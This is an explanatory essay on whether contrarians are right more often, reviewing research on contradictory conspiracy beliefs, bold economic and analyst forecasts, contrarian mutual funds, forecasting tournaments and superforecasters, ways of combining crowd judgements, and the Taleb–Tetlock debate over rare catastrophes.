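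van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, pointed out that people who believe neither theory can produce the same correlation. Imagine 100 people who rate each theory about Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty of them give both theories a 1. Ten give murder a 4 and the faked death a 2, and the other ten do the reverse. Nobody believes both theories, yet the correlation between the two ratings is 0.52.

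In four studies with 7,641 adults, van Prooijen and colleagues found that the positive correlations between beliefs in contradictory conspiracy theories came mostly from people who accepted the official accounts. Among people who rejected the official accounts, the correlation was on average negative. Fewer than 3% of participants endorsed contradictory theories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*, people who reject both theories may also inflate the correlations between beliefs in unrelated conspiracy theories.

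Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, later reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants, including the four above. They converted each rating to a probability and classed people as incoherent if the probabilities of two incompatible theories added up to more than 1. By this measure, 58% of people who scored high on conspiracy thinking were incoherent about at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of those who scored low. Their model's estimate for people at the very top of the scale was 91%.

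The 3% and 91% figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The 3% is the share of all participants, most of whom believed neither theory, who endorsed both. The 91% is an estimate for the most extreme believers, covers any pair they rated, and uses a lower standard for incoherence. On a five-point scale, a person who agrees that Diana was murdered (0.75) and is unsure whether she faked her death (0.5) has a total of 1.25 and counts as incoherent, though many people would consider that ordinary doubt.

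To avoid converting answers into probabilities, Miani and colleagues asked 469 Americans directly for probabilities about invented events. People prone to conspiracy thinking were again more likely to give impossible totals, even when the explanations were innocent, such as a missing child having fallen from a cliff or been caught in an avalanche. So part of the incoherence seems to be a general weakness in handling probabilities, and part comes from being drawn to conspiracies.

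Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, interviewed Serbians who had endorsed incompatible theories and found that some focused on what the theories had in common and played down the details. Someone who does this is mainly confident that the official account is false and has little idea what is true instead. Still, in the same study, beliefs in theories that could not both be true were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so most people noticed the plainest contradictions.

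### Looking for the contrarians who are right

Yudkowsky was more interested in what he called the correct contrarian cluster, a smaller group within the contrarian cluster who hold unpopular views because they have examined the evidence well. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Some people accept it after studying the physics and the arguments. Others accept it because they like the idea that everything imaginable exists somewhere, and he thought these people were probably more likely to believe in homeopathy.

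To find the first kind, he proposed a poll in four steps:

1. List many contrarian views, including some whose truth is uncertain.
2. Ask ten thousand educated people which ones they accept.
3. Pick out those who give the right answers to a few anchor questions, whose answers the pollster is sure of.
4. See what these people believe about the uncertain questions.

Yudkowsky would, for example, look into cold fusion more seriously if the contrarians he thinks are right on clear-cut questions were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in it. He also suggested asking a thousand economists about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and checking whether those who firmly accepted it made different forecasts about the economy.

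Yudkowsky's anchors were that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation is correct, and that "zombies", beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness, are impossible. Readers objected at once to many-worlds, since physicists who understand the mathematics disagree about it. Yudkowsky replied that an anchor has to be true but doesn't have to be easy or widely accepted. But the pollster has to decide which answers are true, and if the pollster is wrong, the poll will find people who share the pollster's mistakes. A Catholic philosopher could run the same poll with different anchors and identify a different group as the correct contrarians.

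Yudkowsky recognised a related weakness in his three anchors, which are more like one another than like a question about diet. People may agree on all three because they share a philosophical outlook, which need not make them good judges of nutrition. Adding anchors from other fields would help, but he thought it would also raise the chance that one of them was wrong. Atheism is also an odd choice because it contradicts public opinion more than the opinion of philosophers.

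Scott Alexander's 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex offered a better kind of anchor, a claim that experts once dismissed and later accepted. He asked whether there is a general factor of correctness, meaning that people who are right about one controversial question are right about others more often than chance would predict. He modeled the idea on intelligence, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. His anchor was the claim that people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture, which archaeologists had long thought was the earliest. Anyone who believed this before experts accepted it rejected the consensus and turned out to be right, regardless of the pollster's own views. However, someone has to record people's opinions before the experts change their minds.

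One such success proves little, because people often get their opinions from the same source. Alexander imagined two rival schools of economists, one with twice as many early believers in the pre-Clovis settlement as the other. A reader pointed out that if everyone in a school followed the same source, a single lucky guess would make the whole school look perceptive. In Alexander's stronger version, one school does better on nine of ten historical questions. If the questions were unrelated and each was a coin toss, a given school would do that well about 1% of the time.

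Alexander tried a rough test with survey answers from LessWrong readers. People with better calibration were slightly more likely to believe in global warming (a correlation of 0.13) and to support immigration (0.06). These effects are tiny, since a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. They also don't show who is likely to be a correct contrarian, because believing in global warming is agreeing with the consensus, and nobody has settled how much immigration a country should have. An unpublished study he worked on found that people with poor calibration were more likely to believe in the paranormal, but that finding concerns people who do worse than the experts, not better. He thought the most intriguing evidence was the consistent success of some tournament forecasters, though they had been tested only on world affairs.

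Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he had never heard of anyone running a poll like his. Alexander's test six years later used answers that LessWrong had collected for other purposes, and it included none of the three anchors. The conspiracy surveys can't replace such a poll, because they cover mostly false theories. They can identify people who reject official accounts too readily, but someone who rejected only false official accounts would give much the same answers as someone who had never doubted anything.

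## Bold forecasts in economics and finance

Checking a contrarian economic forecast is quicker than recording a contrarian opinion and waiting, perhaps for decades, for experts to accept it. Economists and financial analysts publish numbers with dates attached, and the outcome is usually known within a year or so. The average forecast can represent the consensus, so a bold forecast is one that departs from it.

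### Economists who called the surprises

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, asked whether economists who foresee unusual outcomes are better forecasters overall. They used the *Wall Street Journal*'s Survey of Economic Forecasts, in which about 50 economists predicted inflation, interest rates and other figures every six months. Keohane (2011) writes in *That guy who called the big one?* that the data ran from July 2002 to July 2005, and that an outcome counted as extreme if it was 20% higher or lower than the average prediction. For example, if the average forecast for inflation was 2.5%, a result above 3% or below 2% was extreme.

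Economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

Sung Won Sohn, then chief executive of Hanmi Financial, visited a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation in 2005, while other economists expected both to weaken. He was right, and ranked first in that year's survey of forecasters, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

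Sohn did well again in 2024. The Wall Street Journal listed him among the five economists whose January forecasts for the end of that year came closest to the actual figures. That may be skill, but luck would often produce the same result. If the panel always had 55 members and the ranking were random, anyone who took part every year from 2006 to 2024 would have about an 84% chance of making the top five at least once.

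Denrell and Fang explained their finding with a model, which NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who take all the evidence into account seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a single hint predict them often, so they are right about them more often. In the interview, Denrell gave the example of the Beatles. People who judged the band unlikely to succeed were probably sensible, given what anyone knew at the time, and someone who had predicted that it would outdo every other artist would have been right without good reason.

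An economist who correctly forecasts several surprises can still be a worse forecaster than one who forecasts none. Suppose inflation departs sharply from the average forecast in 10 surveys out of 100. A hint, such as a jeans maker with too many orders, appears before 5 of those 10 departures, but also before 9 of the 90 ordinary results. One economist forecasts a departure at every hint and is right 5 times out of 14. That economist gets 14 surveys wrong in total, counting the 9 false alarms and the 5 departures that came without a hint. Another economist knows that the hint is usually misleading, always forecasts close to the average, and gets only 10 surveys wrong.

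The result depends on how good the hints are. If the hint appeared before only 2 of the 90 ordinary results, the economist who acted on it would be right in 5 of 7 bold forecasts and would get 7 surveys wrong, fewer than the economist who stayed near the average. Denrell said that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". His claim goes further than the model, in which bold successes can be a sign of skill if the forecaster's information is good enough.

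Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments, and again the people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors. The participants had no television audience to reward an outrageous guess, so something else must have made some of them bolder than others. Denrell attributed the difference to personality, and Warwick Business School quotes him as saying that the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and nonconformity.

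The field evidence is thin because it covers only three years of six-monthly surveys, or about seven rounds. A writer on Daily Speculations, a website about markets, who had worked on forecasting studies, complained about this and asked why Denrell and Fang had not used a longer or more recent period. The economists were also all predicting the same few figures, so one unexpected turn in interest rates could have ruined the records of everyone who had predicted the opposite. Fifty forecasters therefore provide much less evidence than fifty separate tests would.

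The writer also objected to the measure itself. The correlation between an economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes and their average error was 0.53, and the writer thought some correlation of this kind was bound to appear by chance. People whose forecasts often stray from the average will predict more of the extremes and will usually have larger errors too. But Denrell and Fang give mostly the same explanation themselves, and it doesn't undermine their practical advice.

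The 20% threshold also has odd effects when the figures are small. Short-term interest rates were close to 1% for about a year of the period. If the average forecast was 1.2%, a forecast of 1.5% counted as extreme, though few people would call it bold. If the rate turned out to be 1%, that forecast was 50% too high. The study's evidence therefore covers ordinary surprises in economic statistics, and applying its findings to crashes and crises relies on the model.

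### Nouriel Roubini's later predictions

Keohane applied the finding to Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University and the most famous bold forecaster of the period. In 2006 Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing crash, a surge in oil prices and a severe recession. People in the room thought he sounded like a crank. When the crisis came, journalists called him Dr. Doom, and heads of state asked for his advice.

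Keohane checked three predictions that Roubini made during the crisis:

- In October 2008, he said that hundreds of hedge funds were about to fail and that officials would soon need to suspend trading for one or two weeks. Many hedge funds did shut down, but the markets stayed open.
- In January 2009, he said that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year. It ended the year just under $80.
- In March 2009, he said that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, would fall below 600 that year. It ended the year above 1,115, a gain of 23.5%.

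Keohane's three examples are too few to support the conclusion that Roubini's foresight might be no better than an ordinary person's, especially as Keohane seems to have picked them because they failed. Judging Roubini's accuracy would require a list of all his forecasts, including the unremarkable successes. But all three predictions were too gloomy, and an economist who always leans towards disaster will look brilliant as a crisis begins and will miss the recovery.

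Roubini also suffered little from his errors. His 2006 forecast had given him a platform, and Keohane suggested that this encouraged him to make more and bolder predictions. Keohane cited Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which found that the most sought-after experts were the least accurate.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

Journalists went looking for economists like Roubini after the crash. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that when people examine forecasts only after a disaster, as these journalists did, the forecaster who always predicts disaster comes out best. A good forecaster then has to choose between forecasting accurately and exaggerating the risk to look accurate.

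Suppose each year has a 10% chance of a financial crisis. One forecaster gives that probability every year, and another says every year that a crisis is certain. If people check the forecasts only in crisis years, the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.81 and the second has a perfect 0. Over all years, the first averages 0.09 and the second 0.90.

Forecasters can face prosecution as well as a lost reputation. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years, and Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions in 2015.

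Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster could know and a part that nobody could, which accounted for two thirds of the variance. Outcomes averaged 0, and about 5% were above 1.64. One forecaster knew everything that could be known, one always predicted 0, and an "extremist" knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast.

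| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the least accurate forecaster overall but the most accurate on extreme outcomes. When the outcome was 2, the well-informed forecaster had predicted only 0.67 on average, because most very high outcomes are due in large part to luck. The extremist had predicted 3.17, which was too high but slightly closer.

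An extremist can beat a well-informed forecaster on extreme outcomes only when outcomes are hard to predict. When enough of the outcome was knowable, the well-informed forecaster did better on the extreme outcomes too. The problem is therefore serious for recessions and earthquakes, but would hardly arise for tides.

Supermarket staff notice a sales forecast mainly when a product such as strawberries runs out. In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends instead grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and then checking what happened in each group. Grouping them by outcome makes even a perfect forecast look biased. For instance, among products that sold nothing on a given day, forecasts can be too high but never too low, because sales can't be negative.

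Grouping by forecast also works for crisis warnings. For example, two economists might each state the chance of a banking crisis in each of 20 countries in each of five years. That makes 100 cases, and a crisis occurs in 12 of them.

| Economist | Chance stated | Number of cases | Crises that followed | Share with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Careful | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
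| Alarmist | 10% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 60 | 10 | 17% |

The alarmist gave the 12 crises an average chance of 77%, and the careful economist gave them 28%, so a journalist who looks only at the crises will interview the alarmist. But across all the forecasts in the table, the careful economist's probabilities matched how often crises occurred, whereas five out of six of the alarmist's strong warnings were false alarms. The careful economist's Brier score is 0.09 and the alarmist's is 0.43, where lower is better.

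The alarmist's warnings are still somewhat useful, because crises were about three times as common after a strong warning as after a weak one. But a listener would need to know the full record, not just the ten correct warnings, to adjust a forecast of 90% down to 17%.

People who care mainly about disasters can also decide in advance to give those outcomes more weight, using a scoring rule that still rewards honest forecasts. When Lerch and colleagues did this in their simulation, the extremist came last again. In further experiments, though, these weighted rules were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad.

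### Being right and making money

Investors may not want the most accurate forecaster. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argued in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that skill at predicting whether an event will happen does not lead to good results when the size of the gain or loss varies, and that a good record may even be a bad sign. Suppose a trader pays $1 a year for a contract that pays $30 in a market crash, and one crash comes in 20 years. The trader loses money in 19 of those years but ends up $10 ahead, while the seller is right in 19 years and ends up $10 behind.

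In his interview, Denrell described Taleb as a thoughtful person with a coherent philosophy, though one whose reputation might rest on a few hits. The trader's strategy is profitable only if crashes happen often enough to cover its cost, and one good year cannot show whether they do. If crashes came once in forty years, the trader would pay $40 for every $30 received. Studies of investment funds avoid part of this problem because they measure returns over many funds and years.

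### Bold analysts and contrarian funds

Stockbrokers employ analysts to forecast companies' profits. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, studied these forecasts in the United States from 1989 to 1998. They classed a revised forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the average of other analysts' forecasts, or below both. Forecasts between the two counted as herding. If an analyst had forecast profits of $2.00 a share and the average was $2.10, a new forecast of $2.15 was bold and one of $2.05 was herding.

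Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those of analysts who herded. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Clement and Tse concluded that bold forecasts contain more of what analysts have found out independently, some of which they leave out when they herd.

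The result is similar for mutual funds, which invest the pooled savings of many people. In *Uncommon Value*, Wei, Wermers and Yao (2012) studied American funds that pick their own shares, using data from 1995 to 2008. For each share in each quarter, they checked whether an unusually large proportion of the funds trading it were buying or selling. A fund scored high on their contrarian index if it made large trades in the opposite direction.

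Over the next four quarters, the shares held by the most contrarian fifth of funds on this index outperformed those held by the least contrarian fifth by 1.47 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in the kinds of company the funds owned. Only 53% of the most contrarian funds' trades went against the majority. These funds also disagreed with one another, so they were not simply a smaller herd.

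Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, studied 2,255 funds from 1990 to 2009. They used a different definition, based on how closely each fund's trades followed those that large investors had made in the previous quarter. The tenth of funds that followed most closely earned 2.28 percentage points a year less than the tenth that followed least. After adjustment for the risks the funds took, the gap was between 1.68 and 2.52 points, depending on the method. It lasted for up to two years after the funds were ranked.

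The 2.28-point gap is between the funds that herd least and those that herd most, so it overstates what an investor would gain by choosing a contrarian fund over an average one. If the average fund falls midway between them, the funds that herd least beat it by about 1.1 points a year. The average fund in the sample charged 1.27% a year in expenses, so these funds may have done little more than earn back their fees and match the market.

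### Have the fund results held up?

Wei and colleagues extended their data to 2012 before publishing in 2015. The University of Iowa's *UI study finds funds that invest against the herd see better performance* (2015) reports that contrarian funds were still ahead in the longer sample, and that these funds did 2% better even within the sectors the herd was buying. This is some reassurance, since the extra years followed the financial crisis.

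Neither study covers any year after its publication, when other investors could copy the trades, which would tend to shrink the profit. Jiang and Verardo's data end in 2009, so an investor who read their paper in 2018 and moved money into contrarian funds was relying on a pattern at least nine years old. The two samples also overlap from 1995 to 2009, so the second result is more a check on the method than an independent confirmation.

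Older evidence was weaker. Jiang and Verardo describe a 1995 study of 274 funds between 1975 and 1985, in which the link between herding and performance disappeared after adjustment for the funds' tendency to buy shares that had recently risen. They argue that the study's measure, whether funds bought the same shares at the same time, doesn't show which funds were copying others. They may be right, but the link could also exist only in some decades.

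### Why the findings differ

The four studies used the same everyday idea of boldness to mean quite different things.

| Who | What counted as bold | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists in a newspaper survey | Correctly forecasting an outcome at least 20% from the average forecast | 2002–2005 | More correct bold calls went with larger errors overall |
| Analysts of companies | Forecasting above, or below, both one's last forecast and the average | 1989–1998 | Bold forecasts were more accurate |
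| US mutual funds | Making large trades against the majority of funds | 1995–2008 | Most contrarian fifth ahead by 1.47 points over four quarters |
| US mutual funds | Not following large investors' trades of the previous quarter | 1990–2009 | Least herding tenth ahead by 2.28 points a year |

An analyst who forecasts $2.15 when the average is $2.10 is only 2.4% away from the average. The economists had to be about eight times as far away for their forecasts to count as bold. Clement and Tse's result is therefore good evidence for moving a little beyond the average when one has learned something, but it is no evidence for predicting that a company will collapse. Denrell and Fang's measure also counts successes, and forecasters who overreact have many of them. The other studies judged all the bold forecasts or trades, including failures.

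The forecasters also had access to different information. An analyst who follows a handful of companies can talk to their customers and visit their shops, and may learn something that no rival knows. Economists forecasting national inflation mostly read the same official statistics, so one whose forecast is far from the rest has probably given more weight to a weak hint. Company analysts are closer to the case with 2 misleading hints in the jeans maker calculation, and economists are closer to the case with 9. Wei and colleagues found signs that contrarian funds had such private information. The funds did well even on trades where they went along with the herd, so opposing it cannot fully explain their results.

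Some of the funds' profit came from buying shares at a discount and had little to do with being right about a company. When many funds sell a share at once, the price often falls too far and later recovers, so whoever buys it gets a discount. Economists who make unpopular forecasts get no equivalent reward. Wei and colleagues found that when contrarian funds bought shares that the herd was selling heavily, most of the profit came in the third and fourth quarters afterwards, which fits this explanation. On shares that the herd was selling only lightly, the profit came in the first quarter, which looks more like the result of better information.

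Feedback probably also matters, although none of these studies tested it. An analyst who covers 15 companies, each reporting four times a year, learns 60 times a year whether a forecast was right. An economist who predicts four national figures twice a year gets only eight results, and a single change in the economy can drive them all. The analyst therefore has far more chances to learn which hunches to trust. Someone who specialises in predicting financial crises may get only two or three results in a career.

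In finance it is often safer to be wrong along with everyone else. Jiang and Verardo found that inexperienced fund managers were more likely to lose their jobs, and that following the crowd reduced this risk. Inexperienced managers therefore needed good reasons to go their own way, and the gap in performance between herding and independent funds was wider among them. Wei and colleagues found that contrarian funds tended to have strong past results, which would have made their managers more secure but possibly also overconfident. If overconfidence had been the main reason these managers went against the crowd, their funds should have done worse than the others.

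Public forecasting often rewards boldness. Denrell pointed out that television rewards sports pundits for outrageous predictions, whether or not they come true. He chose the *Journal*'s survey partly because he thought its economists had no reason to slant their forecasts, but the newspaper ranks them, and Sohn made headlines by coming first. An economist who stays near the average will rarely beat 54 others, so one who wants to win has a reason to exaggerate.

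Dissent deserves more attention when the dissenter has more to lose. A young fund manager who sells what everyone else is buying may be out of a job within a year if the price keeps rising, while a television guest who has predicted a crash every year for ten years can expect to be invited back.

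## Scored forecasting tournaments

Television guests can keep predicting crashes because nobody counts their misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock counted them for experts on politics. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. Such deep disagreement made it unclear what their expertise consisted of.

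### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected their forecasts until 2003. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's political freedom growing, shrinking or staying the same, and the experts gave each answer a probability. They gave about 82,000 probabilities in all, or roughly 27,000 forecasts.

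In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts as a group did slightly worse than if they had always assigned equal probabilities to the three possible answers to each question. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. The experts beat a group of undergraduates but lost to simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue.

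A doctorate, long experience, access to secret information and political leaning made little difference to forecasters' accuracy. How they thought mattered more. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and explain most events by it, while "foxes" combine many small things they know and change their minds readily. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

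The experts whom journalists consulted most were less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Producers probably prefer a guest with one clear story to one who keeps qualifying their claims. Media attention may also make experts overconfident, and the correlation alone doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A hedgehog is not necessarily a contrarian. An economist who explains everything by one school's theory may agree with every colleague in that school. Tetlock measured the accuracy of forecasts, not how much they differed from other experts' forecasts, so his study is evidence against relying on a single theory and only indirectly against dissent.

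Tetlock also considered defenses of the hedgehogs in a chapter called "The Hedgehogs Strike Back". One was that they had deliberately exaggerated some dangers because they thought missing a war was worse than predicting one that never comes. Others were that they had been nearly right, or right too early. When he rescored the forecasts under more generous rules that allowed for these defenses, the foxes' lead shrank but did not disappear.

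### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. University teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

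After the first year, the Good Judgment Project selected about 60 people, roughly 2% of participants, solely for having the best Brier scores. It called them superforecasters and put them in teams of about a dozen. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the share as 1.5% and adds that the participants had volunteered, so they were not typical of the public to begin with.

The superforecasters were the top 2% of several thousand volunteers, a group that will include some people who were merely lucky. But about 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, compared with the 2% expected if the ranking were random. Their lead over the other volunteers also grew in the second and third years, whereas luck alone would have returned them to the average in the second year. The growth of the lead is weaker evidence of talent, because by then they had a flattering title and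 much better teammates.

The project won easily. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that its average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. Some of its lead over the analysts, which people often cite as proof that amateurs beat spies, may be due to the formula the project used to combine its volunteers' estimates. The project had tuned that formula for accuracy, while the analysts' forecasts came from trading in a market.

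Superforecasters usually considered the crowd's view even when they disagreed with it. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that these forecasters start from a base rate, adjust it for the details of the case, and then compare the result with other people's views, especially prediction markets and other estimates drawn from crowds. The final forecast combines all of these.

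Suppose a superforecaster gives a government a 20% chance of falling this year, and the crowd gives it 50%. The superforecaster then has reason to find out what the crowd knows. If nothing decisive turns up, they might settle on 30%, which in Sumner's terms gives their own view a weight of two thirds and the consensus one third. Few famous contrarians publish forecasts this moderate, but this one would score better than the crowd's if the government survived.

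### Making the average forecast bolder

The formula that helped the project win corrects a fault in averages. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, show that the average of many people's probabilities is usually too close to 50%. They move it away from 50% with this rule, in which p is the average forecast and a sets the size of the push:

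t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If the average is 70% and the exponent a is 2.5, 0.7 to the power 2.5 is 0.410 and 0.3 to the power 2.5 is 0.049. The adjusted forecast is 0.410 divided by their sum, 0.459, or 89%. The same calculation turns an average of 30% into 11% and leaves an average of 50% unchanged.

One reason for pushing average forecasts towards 0% or 100% is that probabilities can't go beyond those limits. If the right forecast is 99%, someone can guess far too low, such as 70%, but nobody can guess more than one point too high, so errors pull the average down. Using the median avoids this problem.

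The other reason is that each person knows only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. Suppose five people begin at 50%, and each learns a different fact that justifies moving to 60%. Their average is 60%, but someone who knew all five facts would multiply the five odds of 1.5 together, giving odds of about 7.6, or a probability of 88%.

Baron and colleagues tested the rule on 80 questions from the tournament's first year. For the half of forecasters who rated themselves more expert on a question, the best value of a was 2.43, which reduced the Brier score of their average from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert half, the best value was 3.08 and the score fell from 0.196 to 0.139, slightly better than the more expert half. Less expert people know that they are missing more information, so they hedge more, and their average has to be moved further toward 0 or 1.

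These gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the value of a to suit the same questions on which they scored it. They also left out a question they thought misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. The rule makes such forecasts worse. If the crowd had given the event 30% and it happened, moving the forecast to 11% would have raised the squared error from 0.49 to 0.80. Still, including one such question among 81 would have raised the experts' score only to about 0.156, so most of the gain would have remained.

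The rule fails if everyone has the same evidence. If five people read the same newspaper report and all say 60%, they are all relying on the same evidence, so 60% is right. The rule also fails if the individuals are overconfident, in which case the best a is below 1 and the average should move towards 50%. Pushing 70% to 89%, as in the example, improves the score only if such events happen more than about 80% of the time.

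Pushing the average forecast further from 50% can recover evidence that is scattered among many people, but it cannot make a minority's answer win, because an average above 50% stays above 50%. If 90 people are wrong and 10 are right, the push makes the group more confident in the wrong answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can select a minority answer. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how many others they thought would say yes. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. The rule picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

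Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty-five say yes, and on average they expect 80% of people to agree. The other 35 know the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that most people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then 76.5% for yes and 23.5% for no. Since 35% said no, more than predicted, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

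The rule works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can anticipate the mistake others make, while those who make it cannot anticipate the correct answer. This difference usually disappears when the majority is right. For example, Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. If 65 of 100 people say yes and expect 70% agreement, while the 35 who say no are guessing and expect an even split, the average prediction is that 63% will say yes. The actual share, 65%, is slightly higher, so the majority's answer stands.

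Prelec and his colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, doctors' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of works of art. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Weighting votes by confidence did not do as well, because people who wrongly believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania can be as sure as people who know it isn't.

The rule can give the wrong answer when contrarians are mistaken but know that their view is unusual. Suppose 94% of people accept that astronauts landed on the Moon and expect 98% of people to agree, while the 6% who deny it expect 80% to accept it. The average prediction is about 97%. Because only 94% actually accept the landings, the rule concludes that they were fake. Prelec and his colleagues assumed that people reason correctly from real evidence and share an understanding of how opinions would be spread if each answer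 were true, but many conspiracy theorists do neither.

The rule also needs an informed minority. If all hundred people are wrong about the capital, the correct answer gets no votes and cannot be surprisingly popular. The same problem limits the rule's use for forecasting, because often nobody yet knows whether a government will fall.

### Tetlock and Taleb on rare disasters

Taleb, the former options trader who argued that a good record of predictions may be a bad sign, has attacked the tournaments. In 2022 he and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like contests to judge extreme risks. He had praised Tetlock's earlier study for showing that political experts were badly calibrated, and the two wrote a paper together in 2013.

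Two objections emerge from the exchange. The first is that slightly more accurate forecasts of ordinary events are worth nothing if forecasters miss the one event that ruins everyone. For example, a better estimate of next year's average temperature does not help if they overlook a one in 10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree jump. The second is that scores based on common events mean little where a single event can outweigh all the others.

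Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournament was never meant to measure extreme risks. Its questions were ones that their writers put between 10% and 90% likely, because nobody can learn much from questions that are nearly certain. They described the dispute in terms of signal detection theory. Their programme tries to improve forecasters' discernment and leaves policymakers to decide how many false alarms to accept. The rates below are illustrative, based on results from the tournament:

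| Real events caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Taleb wants to be near the bottom row for threats that could spread without limit, and Tetlock wants to improve the middle column. Suppose superforecasters judge 10,000 possible catastrophes, 10 of which are real. At the top row, they catch 5 and raise about 1,600 false alarms. At the bottom row, they catch nearly all 10 and raise about 9,000 false alarms. Each extra catastrophe caught adds about 1,500 false alarms, which may be worthwhile if the catastrophe is a pandemic and each false alarm leads to a few days of planning.

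But if only one of the 10,000 were real, the result would be about 15,000 false alarms. So the choice of row depends on how common real catastrophes are, which is a judgement of probability. This is the strongest part of Tetlock's reply. Without such an estimate, anyone who can imagine a terrible outcome could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb himself accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous.

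Taleb has a stronger case when he questions whether anyone is good at making these estimates. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of selection and training should fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that no one knows how rare an event must be before they disappear. The Brier score is also almost useless for comparing forecasts of such events. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it does not happen, their scores differ by 0.0001. A logarithmic score separates them much more if the disaster does happen, but that may take centuries.

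Tournament results can't support a warning of a rare catastrophe, and years without one don't prove that the warning was foolish. Tetlock and colleagues thought that shorter-term questions could still help. They asked what a president would have done in late 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether a briefer with a good record of scored forecasts would have been more believable.

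### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and others asked 169 people, both superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, disease, climate and AI, to forecast the chance of human extinction by 2100 and of many nearer events. The participants then spent four months trying to persuade one another. The specialists' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's forecasts much, despite payments for good arguments.

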